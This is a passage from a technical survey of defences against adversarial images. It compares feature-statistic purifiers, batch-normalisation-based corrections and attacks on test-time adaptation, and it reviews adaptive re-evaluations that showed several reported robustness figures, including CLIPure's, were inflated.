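Because the training uses no class labels, the same purifier can protect systems that do other tasks. On a standard measure of detection accuracy, the object detector Mask R-CNN scored 59.9 on clean images and 8.1 under a transferred attack at 16/255. When NRP purified the images first, the detector scored 54.4 on clean images and 50.3 under the attack.

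Naseer and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how they had trained NRP. The attacker trained a substitute purifier on the same data, placed it before a ResNet-152 and used BPDA to attack the combination. The resulting images fooled a defended Inception-ResNet 19.6% of the time with one substitute and 19.5% with another, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary transfer attack on the undefended network. This shows some resistance to attackers who know the method, but the test was much easier than the one that broke the guided denoiser, because the attacker never had the real purifier's weights. NRP's training also didn't include attacks on the purifier, since every perturbation targeted the fixed VGG network. Transfer attacks later improved as well. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) reports consistently higher success rates against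 both convolutional networks and vision transformers with NRP in front.

*Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) uses feature statistics to guide an image generator. Its encoder maps the mean and standard deviation of each channel at every layer to a code for StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic pictures. Small changes to the code produce edited copies of the image, such as the same face with a slightly different smile. Nearly all the copies of a clean image keep its label, but fewer than 20% of the copies of an attacked image do. The method used this difference to detect 90 to 100% of attacked images. It does not purify them, and it refines the code with 700 optimisation steps for each image.

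### A bound that links discrepancy to error

Distributional-discrepancy-based Adversarial Defense (DAD), presented in *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), replaces the pairs with batches. The preprint, *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), uses the method's earlier abbreviation.

The motivation is a bound for a classifier with two labels:

error on attacked images ≤ error on clean images + d₁

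Here d₁ is twice the largest gap, over all possible sets of images, between a set's probability under the clean distribution and its probability under the attacked one. The proof assumes that the attack leaves the correct labels unchanged. The bound holds because the two error rates are the probabilities, under the two distributions, of the set of images that the classifier gets wrong. They therefore differ by at most half of d₁, so the published bound is twice as loose as it needs to be. An attack that raises the error from 5% to 100% must produce a gap of at least 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

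Zhang and colleagues conclude that purification should reduce the discrepancy, and that an attacker who reduces it to avoid detection will also weaken the attack. Both conclusions are sound for d₁, but DAD uses MMD because d₁ is too hard to estimate from a finite sample. A small MMD does not guarantee a small d₁, since an attack could produce differences to which the kernel is insensitive. The bound also does not show whether a purifier preserves content, so it cannot rule out one that swaps cats and dogs.

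### How DAD trains its kernel and its denoiser

DAD starts from the kernel of the SAMMD test, which combines a comparison of the classifier's features with a direct comparison of the images. For n clean images x_i and n attacked images z_i, let

H_ij = k(x_i, x_j) + k(z_i, z_j) − k(x_i, z_j) − k(z_i, x_j)

The estimated MMD² is the average of H_ij over all pairs with i ≠ j. Gradient ascent then adjusts the kernel to maximise

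J = MMD² / s, where s² = 4 × the variance of the row averages of H, plus a tiny constant

The ratio is higher for a kernel that shows the discrepancy in most images than for one that gives the same MMD because of a few extreme images. Zhang and colleagues call the distance with the tuned kernel MMD-OPT. On CIFAR-10, tuning usually takes less than a minute.

The denoiser is the same U-Net that Liao and colleagues used. For each training batch, the defender attacks the clean images and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is about eight times the attack budget on CIFAR-10. The denoiser g then learns to minimise

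MMD-OPT(clean images, g(noisy attacked images)) + 0.01 × cross-entropy of the classifier on g(noisy attacked images)

The cross-entropy loss uses the true labels, so it penalises a purifier that swaps cats and dogs. It ties each output to the right class but not to its own clean original. The preprint's ablations vary the noise, the batch size and the detection step but do not include a denoiser trained on cross-entropy alone, so the contribution of the distribution loss is unknown. The guided denoiser trained on labels had already done well against attacks designed without regard to it.

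Both of DAD's training stages use a minimum-margin attack, a fast alternative to AutoAttack, so that the final tests involve attacks not used in training. Training took 56 minutes on two Nvidia A100 cards for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Training on ImageNet took just under ten hours on four A100s.

### Detecting an attack before purifying

At test time, DAD measures the MMD-OPT distance between the incoming batch and a stored batch of clean images. If the distance is below a threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier; otherwise, the denoiser processes every image. The threshold is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet, where the attack budget is smaller and the attacked images lie closer to the clean ones.

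The detection step mainly protects clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser alone gave 85.07% clean accuracy and 71.76% robust accuracy. With detection, DAD reached 94.16% and 67.53%, a gain of about nine points on clean images and a loss of about four on attacked ones.

However, DAD cannot work on single images. Clean accuracy became stable only at about 100 images per batch, and Zhang and colleagues used that size in all their main tests. They suggest queuing users' images until a batch is full, which is practical only where images arrive quickly. They also suggest using DAD to clean a dataset before fine-tuning a model on it, where waiting does not matter.

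A batch can also mix clean and attacked images. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 91.22% when 10% of the images were attacked, 81.77% at 30%, 77.78% at 50% and 67.53% when all of them were. At 10%, the clean images could contribute at most 90 points, so the classifier must have labelled some attacked images correctly. The perturbations came from the attack on the full system, though. An attacker who expected to supply only a few images in each batch could instead attack the undefended classifier and rely on the clean majority to keep the batch below the threshold.

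### How strong was the attack on DAD?

In its reported results, DAD does better than every defence it is compared with. The CIFAR-10 results are for a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, and the ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50 at 4/255.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust adversarially trained network | 87.51 | 63.38 | 64.02 | 34.96 |
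| Most robust diffusion purifier | 90.16 | 55.82 | 70.74 | 42.15 |
| DAD | 94.16 | 67.53 | 78.61 | 53.85 |

Zhang and colleagues attacked the purifiers with PGD, using 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, and averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step. They used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks. The attack on DAD is adaptive because it computes gradients through the denoiser whenever the batch is above the threshold. It was stronger than an adaptive AutoAttack, which left 72.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

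The objective of this attack is a serious problem, however. As the preprint writes out the algorithm, each step increases

MMD-OPT(clean images, attacked images) + 0.01 × cross-entropy

The attack therefore moves the images away from the clean distribution, which makes them easier to detect, and gives little weight to fooling the classifier. An attacker trying to evade the detector would lower the first term.

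The ImageNet results suggest that this could work. Raising the threshold from 0.025 to 0.030 cut robust accuracy from 53.75% to 0.46%, while clean accuracy stayed the same. The attacked batches apparently had distances just below 0.030, so at the higher threshold they reached the classifier without purification. DAD uses a threshold of 0.02. An attack that lowered the distance by about a third and still fooled the classifier would leave DAD with almost no robust accuracy on ImageNet, but the preprint does not test such an attack.

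An attack that also tries to evade the detector would probably be less successful, as it was when Gao and colleagues tested SAMMD. But SAMMD can retune its kernel on the suspect images, whereas DAD's kernel is fixed before deployment, so an attacker can target it directly. The reported robust accuracies should therefore be read as results against one particular attack. DAD's reported speed, 32 seconds for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on one A100, is easier to trust.

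### Relations between patches of the same image

In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) object that purifiers concentrate on aligning attacked images with clean ones and neglect how the parts of a single image relate. This applies to DAD, whose kernel compares pooled features, which discard position, and so captures layout only by comparing pixels directly. It applies less to the paired losses, because matching every feature to the clean original at every position would also match the relations between positions.

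Their measure comes from masked autoencoders (MAEs), networks that divide an image into patches, hide some of them and reconstruct the hidden ones from the rest. An MAE computes an attention matrix at each layer:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K each contain one vector of d learned features per patch, and row j of A gives the weight of every patch in the update of patch j. The product QKᵀ relates pairs of positions by summing over features, whereas a Gram matrix relates pairs of channels by summing over positions. QKᵀ therefore records which parts of the picture resemble each other.

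The attention matrix variation, ‖A_attacked − A_clean‖, measures how much an attack changes the MAE's attention. In one photograph, the MAE reconstructed a hole in a piece of tape mainly from a similar hole and the surrounding patches. After an attack, it relied on distant patches with different colours and shapes. Across 150 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the variation rose sharply even for small perturbations, then levelled off as they grew.

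An ideal purifier would minimise this variation directly, but that requires the attention matrix of the clean image. Dou and colleagues minimise the MAE's reconstruction loss instead, which they can compute from the received image. They justify this with a bound of the form

loss on attacked images ≥ ½ × loss on clean images + a × mean squared variation − b

where a and b are constants. A low reconstruction loss on the left therefore limits how large the variation can be. They describe the two minimisation problems as equivalent, which is more than the bound proves, since its constants may be too loose to matter in practice. Still, the loss and the variation fell together when they purified 100 attacked images from each dataset. A limit on the pixel changes is important here, because a plain grey picture would be the easiest of all to reconstruct.

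AMRM-Pure trains its autoencoder in advance, then purifies each image by running signed gradient descent on its pixels, much as SOAP does. The guided denoiser and DAD purify in one pass. One version of AMRM-Pure uses an MAE, and another uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns from masked patches. Two further versions fine-tune these models on the classification loss, with images that attack the purifier and classifier together, which the guided denoiser's training lacked.

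The table shows accuracies for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet. The attack was PGD with 200 steps, 20 noise draws per step and exact gradients through the whole system, at 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Version | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 88.57 | 40.53 | 65.34 | 14.28 | 67.53 | 24.75 |
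| MaskDiT | 92.03 | 50.57 | 70.03 | 24.39 | 75.52 | 32.29 |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 90.09 | 45.15 | 66.28 | 19.53 | 78.85 | 29.48 |
| MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.11 | 62.13 | 69.87 | 29.91 | 79.52 | 36.87 |

Each figure is an average over five random seeds, with 512 randomly chosen test images. A single run on 512 images has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the best version's one-point lead over the strongest rival purifier on ImageNet is weak evidence that it is better. Its lead of more than six points on CIFAR-10 is more convincing.

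MaskDiT reached 42.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when used as an ordinary diffusion purifier, which adds noise to the image and removes it again. Minimising the model's reconstruction loss raised this to 50.57%. The same optimisation raised the fine-tuned model's robust accuracy from 47.57% to 62.13%.

These results support using reconstruction loss for purification more clearly than they support the explanation based on attention. Dou and colleagues tested a convolutional autoencoder without attention, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 6.75%, compared with 40.53% for the MAE. But the two networks differ in more than attention, and the convolutional one also had lower clean accuracy, so it may simply have been a worse model of images. The method is also slow. On an Nvidia A40, a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images took 18 seconds with the MAE and 33 seconds with MaskDiT, before fine-tuning.

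## Can the statistics be corrected inside the network instead of in the image?

A defender who controls the classifier can correct features between layers instead of changing them indirectly by editing pixels. Batch normalisation layers are the natural place to do this because they already rescale every channel with a mean and a standard deviation, and correcting these two numbers takes very little computation.

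### Stored statistics or those of the current batch

During training, a batch normalisation layer takes one channel at a time and computes the mean μ_B and standard deviation σ_B of its values, over all positions in all images of the batch. It then replaces each value x with

a · (x − μ_B)/σ_B + b

where a and b are learned numbers that let the network choose a new scale and centre for the channel. Before a and b come in, every channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the batch.

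A deployed classifier may receive only one image at a time, so the layer also keeps a running average of the batch means and variances during training and uses that average at test time. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) explains that the batch statistics and the running averages usually converge by the end of ordinary training, so it hardly matters which the layer uses. In a ResNet-152, the means agreed but the variances still differed on some channels.

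The choice between stored and batch statistics matters more when the test images differ from the training images. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0.5 and a stored standard deviation of 0.2, and an attack raises all its values by 0.1 in every image of a batch. A value that should be 0.7 is now 0.8, and a layer that uses stored statistics normalizes it to 1.5 instead of 1.0. If the layer uses batch statistics, the result is still 1.0, because the mean has also risen by 0.1, to 0.6. Using batch statistics therefore matches the mean and variance of the batch to those of the training data in a single step, without a loss or a gradient.

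But using batch statistics corrects only what the images in the batch have in common. If the attacker altered one image in 100, the batch mean would be 0.501 and the attacked value would still come out at about 1.5. If the attack raised the channel in half of the images and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the mean would not change. Batch statistics can also remove differences unrelated to an attack. In a batch of only cats, the layer would subtract whatever raises a channel in all cats. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that such methods typically need a large set of test images from the same distribution, preferably from several classes.

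### Batch statistics raised accuracy on attacked batches

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, tried this on five datasets. They suspected that stored statistics make a network vulnerable because the normalization layers estimate them from clean images, and an attack shifts the features away from them. They took trained networks and, without changing any weights, switched these layers to the statistics of the attacked batch of 128 images. The table shows accuracy under the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

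| Dataset | Budget | Clean, stored | Clean, batch | BIM, stored | BIM, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51/255 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 7.7 | 69.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15/255 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 1.5 | 32.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 18.0 |

These gains are large for a change that involves no training, which suggests that mismatched statistics cause part of the damage. If so, switching to batch statistics should help less after adversarial training, because the stored statistics then already reflect attacked images. It did help less on CIFAR-10 under PGD, where the relative gain in accuracy was 102% after ordinary training and 31% after adversarial training.

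The evidence for this cause is not conclusive, however. The gain was much smaller in some networks. Under BIM on CIFAR-10, for example, a VGG-16 improved only from 53.7% to 57.6%. Awais and colleagues also tested networks that store no statistics. They write that these always beat batch normalisation under attack, but in their own results one such network scored 17.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 23.7% for batch normalisation. Benz (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, explains the vulnerability differently, saying that batch normalisation makes a network depend more on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. Both explanations could be true, and under either one a network without batch normalisation would be less vulnerable.

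Batch statistics have bigger problems as a defence. The attacker in these tests altered every image in the batch, the case where a shared correction works best. Awais and colleagues also do not state whether the attack's gradient passed through the batch statistics. If the attacker computed the perturbations with stored statistics, the attack was defence-unaware, and part of the gain may come from classifying the images with a slightly different network from the one under attack. An adaptive attacker would recompute the statistics at every step and differentiate through them. Accuracy also collapsed with small batches.

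Awais and colleagues therefore proposed a new layer, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the channel's range instead of its standard deviation:

(x − μ) / (largest value − smallest value)^p

RobustNorm divides activations by their range raised to a power p, which was 0.2 in most experiments. On CIFAR-10 under the BIM attack, it raised the accuracy of a 38-layer ResNet from 18.8% to 71.2%. The range depends only on the largest and smallest values, so a single unusual image could change it for the whole batch. The small power limits this effect, since doubling the range increases the divisor by only 15%. RobustNorm can also use a stored mean, which helps when batches are small.

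### A second network can supply the statistics

Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, take the statistics from a different network. Their method, ABNN, sends each image through two networks in parallel. The target model, a ResNet-18, does the classification. The substitute model is a VGG-19 that has learned from ImageNet and then stays frozen. After each convolutional block of the target, an adaptive layer combines the target's features z_t with the substitute's features z_s:

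z′ = a_s · [ σ(z_s) · (z_t − μ(z_t))/σ(z_t) + μ(z_s) ] + b_s

The inner fraction removes the target's mean and standard deviation, and the layer replaces them with the substitute's. A small encoder computes a_s and b_s from z_s. Suppose an attack raises the target's mean in one channel from 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves its standard deviation at 0.2, while the substitute's mean and standard deviation are 0.3 and 0.1. A value one standard deviation above the target's mean is 0.7 before the attack and 1.0 after it. The bracket equals 0.4 both times, so the shift has no effect.

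This is a neat answer to the reference problem, because it takes the reference from the received image rather than from a dataset average. Its weakness is that the substitute also receives the attacked image. If the attack raised the substitute's mean from 0.3 to 0.35, the bracket would be 0.45. Lo and Patel argue that the substitute's statistics stay relatively clean, since an attacker concentrates on the target model and the substitute learned from different data. But an attacker who differentiates through both networks has no reason to leave the substitute's statistics unchanged, and Lo and Patel do not report how far they move.

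The attacker in the tests knew the whole system. ABNN contains no randomness and no steps that block gradients, so PGD could run on the two networks together. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | Relative cost of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.4 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 83.3 | 51.6 | 12 |
| ABNN | 87.5 | 31.5 | 3 |

ABNN is more accurate overall than adversarial training as long as fewer than about 17% of images are attacked, and it takes a quarter of the computation to train. Its 31.5% probably overstates its robustness, because the attack used only five steps, which is weak by the standards of this field. The tests of DAD on the same dataset used 200. Lo and Patel also did not run AutoAttack. It is hard to know how much the substitute's statistics contribute without a version of ABNN that keeps the adaptive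 layers but drops those statistics.

They applied the same idea to UCF-101, a collection of short videos of 101 human actions. ABNN reduced clean accuracy far more there, from 93.0% to 68.3%. Its accuracy under PGD at 1/255 was 43.4%, compared with 58.6% for OUDefend, a method based on adversarial training. When the attacker could paste a rectangular patch over 10% of the frame, ABNN scored 24.4%, while OUDefend, which had been trained against PGD but not patches, scored 13.6%.

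### FSU adds noise to the statistics

Wang and colleagues built a module called Feature Statistics with Uncertainty (FSU) after finding that attacks narrow the spread of feature statistics. It follows an idea from *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, which treats each feature statistic as a draw from a Gaussian distribution rather than a fixed number. That earlier method resamples the statistics during training so that the network performs better on unfamiliar kinds of image.

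For one channel of one image, FSU measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all positions. It also measures how much these two numbers vary from image to image, as the standard deviations Σ_μ and Σ_σ. It then draws two random numbers, ε_μ and ε_σ, from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes new statistics:

μ′ = μ + α · ε_μ · Σ_μ

σ′ = σ + β · ε_σ · Σ_σ

Here α and β set the strength of the noise. Finally, FSU rebuilds every feature value z in the channel:

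z′ = σ′ · (z − μ)/σ + μ′

In an invented example, a channel has μ = 0.5, σ = 0.2, Σ_μ = 0.1 and Σ_σ = 0.05, and α and β are both 1. A value of 0.9 lies two standard deviations above the mean. If the random draws are ε_μ = −1 and ε_σ = 0.5, the new mean is 0.4, the new standard deviation is 0.225 and the value becomes 2 × 0.225 + 0.4 = 0.85.

The last formula looks like the one in ABNN, but nothing in it comes from a clean source. Substituting μ′ and σ′ gives

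z′ = z + β · ε_σ · Σ_σ · (z − μ)/σ + α · ε_μ · Σ_μ

Both random numbers average 0, so the expected value of z′ is z, as Wang and colleagues derive. On average, FSU therefore leaves an attacked feature unchanged. If an attack lowered an image's channel mean from 0.9 to 0.8, FSU is as likely to lower it further as to raise it. The spread across many images grows, by 41% for the means when α is 1, but this restores the width of the distribution without returning any particular image to its original place in it.

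The variance follows from the same expression. With the image fixed and the two draws independent,

Var(z′) = β² · Σ_σ² · ((z − μ)/σ)² + α² · Σ_μ²

In the example this variance is 0.02, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.14. Wang and colleagues' printed formula appears to swap α and β, and it adds 1 to each. The extra 1s might account for the natural variation of μ and σ between images, but the swap looks like a mistake. Stretching a channel around its mean does not move a value equal to that mean, so only α can affect that value's variance, yet the printed formula makes it depend on β. The version above is therefore the better one for tuning the two strengths separately.

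FSU uses the same two random draws at every position in a channel, so the whole feature map shifts and stretches together. This noise doesn't cancel when a later layer averages over the map, as independent noise at each position mostly would. FSU leaves the pattern within the map, (z − μ)/σ, unchanged, so any changes the attack made to that pattern remain.

FSU gave almost no benefit under AutoAttack, the hardest of the reported tests. Accuracy was 46.82% without FSU and at most 47.10% with it, a difference that would be 28 images on a test set of 10,000.

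The Carlini-Wagner test is easier for a noisy defence to pass. Wang and colleagues ran the attack with its confidence setting at 0, so its objective does not reward changing an image further once the wrong class has the highest score. Suppose the wrong class leads by 0.01 and the noise typically changes that lead by 0.5. The true class would then have the higher score 49% of the time, even though the noise contains no information about it. An attacker who expected noise could raise the confidence setting to produce a larger lead. The test also has no stated limit on perturbation size, so its accuracies are not comparable with results at 8/255.

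Randomness also makes the PGD results harder to interpret. One experiment used ten steps of PGD and ten trials, which shows how much accuracy varies between runs but doesn't make the attack stronger. Other results come from single runs with a fixed seed. Wang and colleagues do not mention averaging the attacker's gradients over several draws of the noise, which is the usual way to attack a random defence. An attacker might not need to do this, because the network without FSU has the same features on average and its gradient has no noise.

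### Malicious images can change the labels of others

When a classifier uses batch statistics instead of stored ones, the label it gives one image depends on the other images in the batch. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) turned this weakness into an attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled test images to adjust a classifier to new conditions, such as snow or camera noise. Most of these methods start by replacing the stored statistics with those of the batch, the same switch that raised accuracy on attacked batches in 2020.

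The earlier channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If 10 images in a batch of 200 have a mean of 5 instead, the batch mean rises to 0.725 and the standard deviation to about 1. The normalised value of an unaltered image with a value of 0.7 then falls from 1.0 to just below 0, so the next layer receives a quite different input for that image.

The Distribution Invading Attack chooses the malicious images with PGD. At each step, the attacker recomputes the batch statistics, measures the loss for the victim image and the desired wrong label, and follows the gradient back through the statistics to the pixels of the malicious images. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the classifier's weights and can see the rest of the batch. This is a strong assumption, but it might hold for a malicious insider. In the main tests, the malicious images could be any valid pictures.

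The table shows how often an untouched victim image received a randomly chosen wrong label when the network used statistics from batches of 200 images. The datasets are versions of CIFAR and ImageNet with corruptions such as blur and noise.

| Dataset | 5 malicious images | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | not reported | 25.9% | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | not reported | 46.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
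| Corrupted ImageNet | 80.8% | 99.5% | 100% | not reported |

Wu and colleagues also limited the malicious images to changes of 8/255, which are almost invisible. The attack then needed more malicious images, but with 32 it still succeeded nearly every time on ImageNet. When the attack targeted all the other images rather than a single victim, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the untouched ImageNet images from 47.8% to 79.0%.

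They suspect that having more batch normalisation layers makes a network easier to attack. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 79.1% for a VGG-19 with 16 such layers and 92.8% for a ResNet-26 with 28. The attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) uses the same link between images. It perturbs some images in a batch so that others, which carry a trigger, get the label the attacker wants.

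### Repairs that lean on the stored statistics

Going back to stored statistics would stop the attack completely but give up the benefit of adapting. Wu and colleagues looked for a compromise and tested three fixes on corrupted ImageNet.

One option is to start from an adversarially trained network. This cut the attack's success rate by about 80% with 8 malicious images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

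Another repair mixes the two sets of statistics:

μ = τ · μ(stored) + (1 − τ) · μ(batch)

σ² = τ · σ²(stored) + (1 − τ) · σ²(batch)

In this formula, a higher τ gives more weight to the stored values, although the accompanying text reverses the two extremes. Setting τ to 0.6 reduced the success of 20 malicious images to about 20% on the adversarially trained networks, and accuracy on the corrupted photographs began to fall only above 0.6. In the example with ten malicious images, the same setting would give the untouched value as 0.17, which is better than 0 but still far from 1.0 because the extreme images inflate the variance so much. Mixing also weakens the correction that made batch statistics attractive against ordinary attacks. When an attack raises every image by 0.1, the layer removes only 40% of the shift at τ = 0.6.

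The attack shifts the statistics of later layers most, so for their final repair Wu and colleagues used stored statistics in the last few layers and mixed statistics elsewhere. With stored statistics in the last 8 layers, the success of 20 malicious images fell by about 40% on an ordinarily trained network. Using them in the last 16 layers lowered accuracy on the corrupted photographs by about 2%. Mixing and layer selection together cut the attack's success by about 50% on the ordinary network and 40% on the adversarially trained one. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls more of the batch may still succeed with high probability.

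Later work looks for estimates that a few bad images cannot shift as easily. *MedBN* (2024) is a defence against malicious images for networks that adapt their batch normalisation. In the example above, a median would work better than a mean because ten extreme images out of 200 would leave the median close to 0.5. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) studies estimates of the mean and variance under adversarial perturbations. Stein shrinkage moves many noisy estimates towards a common point, which reduces their total error but introduces some bias in each.

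## How much accuracy survives an attacker who knows the defence?

An attacker who knows that a purifier matches feature statistics can look for perturbations that don't change those statistics, or attack the purifier and the classifier together. When independent researchers have tried such attacks, most purifiers have lost much or all of the robustness their designers reported.

### Two ways to use knowledge of the purifier

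Let L(x) be the matching loss, the distance between an image's statistics and the reference. The attacker can add it to the attack's own objective and maximise

cross-entropy(x + d) − λ · L(x + d)

where λ sets the weight on keeping the statistics normal. If L is already low, the purifier has little to correct.

An attacker who knows the defence can usually change an image in many ways that barely affect the matched statistics. A Gram matrix for 64 channels has 2,080 distinct entries, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. To a first approximation, at least 992 independent directions in pixel space therefore leave the Gram matrix unchanged, and the attacker can search among them for one that changes the label.

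An attacker can get past even a purifier that matches the 512 channel means at the end of a ResNet-18. The class scores depend only on these means, so changing the label requires changing at least one of them. But the purifier has no record of their original values, so its target is clean images in general. A ship altered so that its final features resemble those of a typical frog already meets that target, and the classifier labels it "frog".

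The attacker's other option is to differentiate through the purifier. One purification step is P(x) = x − α∇L(x), and by the chain rule the attacker needs

(I − αH) · (gradient of the classification loss at P(x))

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, which measures how ∇L changes as the pixels change. A purifier with N steps contributes N such factors. The identity version of BPDA leaves out αH.

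Suppose the image has one pixel and L = ½k(x − r)², where r is the reference value, so H is k. If αk is 0.9, the purifier removes 90% of the pixel's deviation from r. The perturbation then has a tenth of its former effect, but the gradient still has the right sign, and PGD uses only the sign. If αk is 1.9, the purifier overshoots r, the factor 1 − αk is −0.9, and the identity version of BPDA moves the pixel the wrong way. Where L is flat, k is 0 and the perturbation passes through at full strength. Matching therefore protects a classifier only to the extent that L is steep in the directions that change the label.

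In published tests, adding the defence's loss to the attack has usually been the weaker approach, as it was against SOAP and ZeroPur.

### Nine defences re-tested

Croce and colleagues divided defences that do extra computation at test time into input purification, which changes the image, and model adaptation, which changes the network's parameters or features. They also recorded whether each defence used an iterative algorithm, an auxiliary network, randomness or additional images. All nine defences in their study were iterative, and seven relied on an auxiliary network.

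They then built an attack for each defence. The table shows percentage robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 8/255 unless another budget is given. The attacks differ between rows, so the useful comparison is between each defence and its own classifier.

| Defence | What it does at test time | Designers' figure | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes features through a layer designed to settle at stable points | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
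| Closed-loop control (2/255) | Adds corrections to the features at each layer | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| HD | Moves the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Anti-adversary | Moves the image to make the predicted label more certain | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| SOAP | Lowers the loss of a second task | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step towards what a discriminator rates as clean | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
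| AID-purifier | Moves the image until a discriminator rates its features as clean | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Natural supervision | Lowers a contrastive loss computed from features | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| ADP | Adds noise, then follows a learned score | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

Five of these defences started from a classifier that was already robust. None of them improved its accuracy under attack, and four lowered it by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Of the four defences that started from a non-robust classifier, only ADP gained more than six points.

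Closed-loop control and AID-purifier come closest to matching statistics at intermediate layers. Closed-loop control learns a compressed description of each layer's features on clean images, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. At test time it chooses corrections that make the features easy to rebuild from this description. Its designers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to push the corrections towards zero. Croce and colleagues replied that the defence could fail with corrections of any size. In their reproduction, its accuracy was 34.5% against PGD that ignored the defence, 9.5% against the same attack with BPDA, and 5.6% against a self-tuning version of PGD.

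AID-purifier uses a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish attacked images from clean ones by their intermediate features. Its designers tried adding the discriminator's output to the attack's objective, but this did not make the attack stronger. When Croce and colleagues attacked the full system with BPDA, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.8%, compared with 56.0% for perturbations aimed at the classifier alone. On SVHN, the purifier appeared to help at a perturbation size of 12/255, raising accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but a longer attack lowered this to 25.0%. Ordinary adversarial training can exceed 40%.

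Croce and colleagues attacked SOAP with a modified BPDA that averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images, not just the final one, so that the attack pushed each of them towards a wrong label.

A default setting in AutoAttack had inflated some of the original figures. When the attack fails, or the classifier already mislabels the image, AutoAttack returns the original image. A researcher who runs it on a robust classifier and passes the results to a purifier is therefore testing the purifier mostly on clean images. SODEF scored 60.9% on such a test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues kept the perturbation with the highest loss, whether or not it had fooled the classifier.

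### How a missing gradient made CLIPure look robust

Three years later, a much more prominent result failed for a related reason. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purified the embedding that CLIP computes for an image, which is the list of numbers that CLIP compares with its captions. CLIPure-Cos takes ten gradient steps that increase the embedding's cosine similarity to the caption "a photo of a.", which names no class. This blank caption serves as the reference, in place of feature statistics. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model from the image generator DALL-E 2 to estimate how likely an embedding is, and moves the embedding towards more likely values.

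CLIPure-Cos takes only 1.14 times as long to run as CLIP alone. In the first results, it scored 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, where CLIP alone scored zero. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 76.3%, so a strong attack with full access to the system had apparently lowered its accuracy there by less than four points.

An appendix to a later version explains the error. Each purification step contains a gradient, so an attack through the purifier needs the gradient of a gradient, the H in the formula above. PyTorch, the library used for the attack, computes this only if the programmer sets the create_graph option to true. Zhang and colleagues left it at its default, false, so the attack treated every purification update as a constant.

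This is probably only part of the explanation, because treating the updates as constants should still have left an attack much like the identity version of BPDA. According to the appendix, backpropagation also stopped at the purifier's output, which would better explain why the attack achieved so little.

For the correction, Zhang and colleagues ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients, at 8/255 on 512 images from each of 13 datasets.

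| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Square Attack | Mean of 13 datasets, clean | Mean of 13 datasets, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 95.70 | 4.10 | 73.48 | 3.61 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.51 | 3.71 | 73.45 | 3.56 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 93.95 | 74.61 | 71.14 | 59.30 |

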